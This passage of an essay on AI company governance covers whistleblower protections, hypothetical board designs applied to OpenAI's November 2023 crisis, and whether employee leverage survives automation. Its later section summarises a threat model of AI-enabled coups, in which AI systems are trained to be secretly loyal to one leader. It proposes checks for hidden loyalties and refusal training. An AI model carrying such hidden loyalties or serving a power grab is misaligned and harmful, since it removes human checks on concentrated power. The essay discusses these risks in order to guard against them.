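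Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Under the rules summarised by Greenberg Traurig (2025), anyone who makes a report gets monthly updates on the investigation, and officers and directors get a quarterly summary of reports and responses. These summaries address one of the main weaknesses of mission guardians, who otherwise hear mostly what executives choose to tell them. But a quarterly summary could arrive too late for a model due for release in three weeks.

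The protections cover few people. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that a covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the training computers and discovers that someone has switched off a monitoring system may not qualify. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, but it mainly protects reports of lawbreaking.

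The Act also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that worsened the delusions of thousands of users one at a time would not count. The Act does not protect someone who goes to journalists or an outside research group. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed were probably covered employees, but their contacts with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research were not reports to any recipient the Act lists.

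The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more people, including former employees and independent contractors. It would protect reports of security weaknesses, violations of federal law, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, even if the danger breaks no law. Grassley tried to fast-track the bill in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

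Even a broad law is hard to use, because the employee usually has to show why she lost her job. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. In October, in a statement carried by Financial Express, the company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and colleagues deciding whether to speak up may not be able to either.

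### The designs applied to November 2023

Nobody can rerun the five days in which OpenAI's staff overturned their board's decision, so the results in this table are reasoning, not evidence.

| Design | Who would have decided | What they would have known | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff hold a third of the board seats | Outside and staff directors | Ilya Sutskever's memo, if the outside directors shared it | Dismissal goes through if the outside directors agree, and a revolt is still likely |
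| Second chamber | The board and an elected staff chamber, each with a veto | The memo, or a summary of it | Altman stays, and no director has to resign |
| Secret ballot | All 770 or so employees | Whatever the board published, and Altman's reply | A majority against the dismissal, but possibly for an inquiry first |
| Suspensive veto | Staff force a review, then the board decides | An outside inquiry's findings | Altman probably returns, and more of the old directors keep their seats |
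| Protected disclosure | The board alone | Perhaps more complaints, from more people | The same vote, possibly with better evidence |

The effect of giving staff board seats depends on whether executives have seats too. Four of OpenAI's six directors voted against Altman, and the other two were Altman and Greg Brockman. If three staff directors had joined that board and sided with Altman, the vote would have been five to four in his favour. But a German supervisory board may not include the executives it supervises. On a board like that, with four outside directors and two from the staff, the outside directors could still have dismissed him.

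The other directors might also have kept the evidence from the staff directors. Sutskever had kept his memo from Altman, and a director elected by Altman's admirers would have looked like a risk. French boards have excluded employee directors less openly by keeping them off committees.

Better information might have changed what the staff asked for. Many of them were angry because the board had given no reasons, and a guaranteed inquiry would have answered that complaint without removing any directors. The information might not have changed their view of Altman, though, since Sutskever and Mira Murati knew most of what was in the memo and still signed the letter for his return.

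This makes the suspensive veto the most promising of the five designs for a dispute like OpenAI's, but Altman would have had to go on leave during the review, because he could have influenced the witnesses if he had stayed in charge. WilmerHale's later review took about three months, and OpenAI probably could not have waited that long while Microsoft was offering to hire all its employees.

None of the designs would have removed that offer. Staff who lost a ballot or disliked the review's findings could still have threatened to leave together. American union contracts often deal with this by combining a promise not to strike with a right to arbitration. Employees of AI companies could make a similar promise in return for a power to delay. They could still resign individually, but it would be harder to organise a mass threat during the review.

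### Will the leverage last?

All of this assumes that AI companies will keep needing their employees. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* why powerful people might stop needing anyone's cooperation. A leader who wants to seize power has always needed soldiers to fight for him and officials to carry out his orders, and enough refusals can stop him. If AI systems could do that work, he would no longer have to persuade anybody. Developers could train the systems to be loyal to him, possibly in secret, and he could keep the most capable ones for himself.

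Their main concern is the overthrow of governments, but the argument also applies to companies. A chief executive who can assign a project to thousands of AI agents does not have to worry about whether forty researchers object, and may not even have to tell them about it.

The conclusion depends on two demanding assumptions: that AI systems could replace the scarcest people, not just the average engineer, and that they would do as they are told. Davidson and colleagues propose training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, checking them for hidden loyalties, and giving several parties access to the most powerful ones. A well-trained AI system might take over the engineer's role of refusing. But the people who set its rules would decide what it refused, and they would probably work for the company.

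AI companies say that their own models now write much of their code and carry out some of their research. These claims deserve caution because the companies sell the models and usually do the measuring. Even when a model performs most of the tasks in a project, a researcher may still have to choose the question and notice when the answer is wrong. A board therefore cannot infer from the share of tasks automated how many resignations the company could survive.

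Judging by the labour market in October 2026, an AI company could not survive losing many of its top researchers. Curi reported that they were in extremely short supply and that some had become nearly as influential in the debate over AI regulation as Altman or Dario Amodei. Besides very high pay, they had negotiated favourable vesting schedules, which presumably mean they lose less money by leaving. Companies would have little reason to offer such terms if they expected AI to replace these people within months. But companies may be paying so much because they expect the next year or two to decide who wins, in which case researchers could still lose their leverage suddenly afterwards.

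The leverage condition implies that automation could weaken a threat to resign. In the earlier example, the board gave up a $200 million contract because 200 people with scarce skills threatened to leave, and the expected loss from that threat was $900 million. If AI could do enough of their work to cut the cost of losing each person from $6 million to $1 million, the expected loss would fall to $150 million, and the board would sign the contract.

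Leverage might not fall steadily, though. Suppose AI replaces 180 of the 200, and the remaining 20 each supervise so much automated work that losing one costs $50 million. If there is still a 75% chance that they mean it, the expected loss is 0.75 × 20 × $50 million, or $750 million, almost as much as before. But a chief executive could win over or pay off 20 people more easily than 200, and the 20 are less likely to include anyone who disagrees with him. Partial automation could therefore make employee power less representative well before that power disappears.

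### Would formal rights outlast leverage?

An employee's right under law or a charter does not depend on how much it costs to replace that employee. German stock corporations that incorporated before August 1994 still must give workers a third of their supervisory board seats, more than thirty years after parliament dropped the rule for new ones. Shareholders challenged this as arbitrary, but Jäger and colleagues note that the Federal Constitutional Court upheld it as recently as 2014. By contrast, Google's weapons pledge, which was only company policy, lasted less than seven years.

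Many employee rights depend on how many employees a company has. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff in 2026, so under German rules they would elect half of its supervisory board. If automation cut the workforce below 2,000, their share would fall to a third, and at 500 or fewer it would generally disappear. A company could also do its most sensitive work in a new subsidiary with very few human staff.

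SB 53 has the same weakness, because it protects people whose job is to assess or manage risk. If AI systems took over most of the monitoring, few people would both qualify for protection and see anything worth reporting. A law could require companies to keep a minimum number of people who have full access to safety records and can report directly to the regulator. Those people would have nothing to threaten the company with, so the requirement would work only if the regulator listened to them and had the power to act.

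A permanent veto would be a worse right to preserve than a right to delay a launch and call in reviewers. If only 20 employees remained at a company worth a trillion dollars, a staff chamber would give them the legal power to block its decisions. They would probably own a good deal of its stock, and no one outside the company could vote them out. A right to delay would be safer with so few employees, because someone else would make the final decision.

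Employees who want such rights have a reason to ask for them soon. A company may agree to a power of delay while their departure would still be a disaster, but it has little to gain by granting one to people it can easily replace. Employees would also need to make the right hard to revoke. OpenAI's safety committee has some protection of this kind, because the company cannot change its agreement with the attorneys general on its own. A right written only into Anthropic's charter might be less secure, since the founders control just over half of the general votes. In 2023 OpenAI's staff could probably have obtained almost any rule on how the board would make such decisions in future, but their letter did not ask for one.
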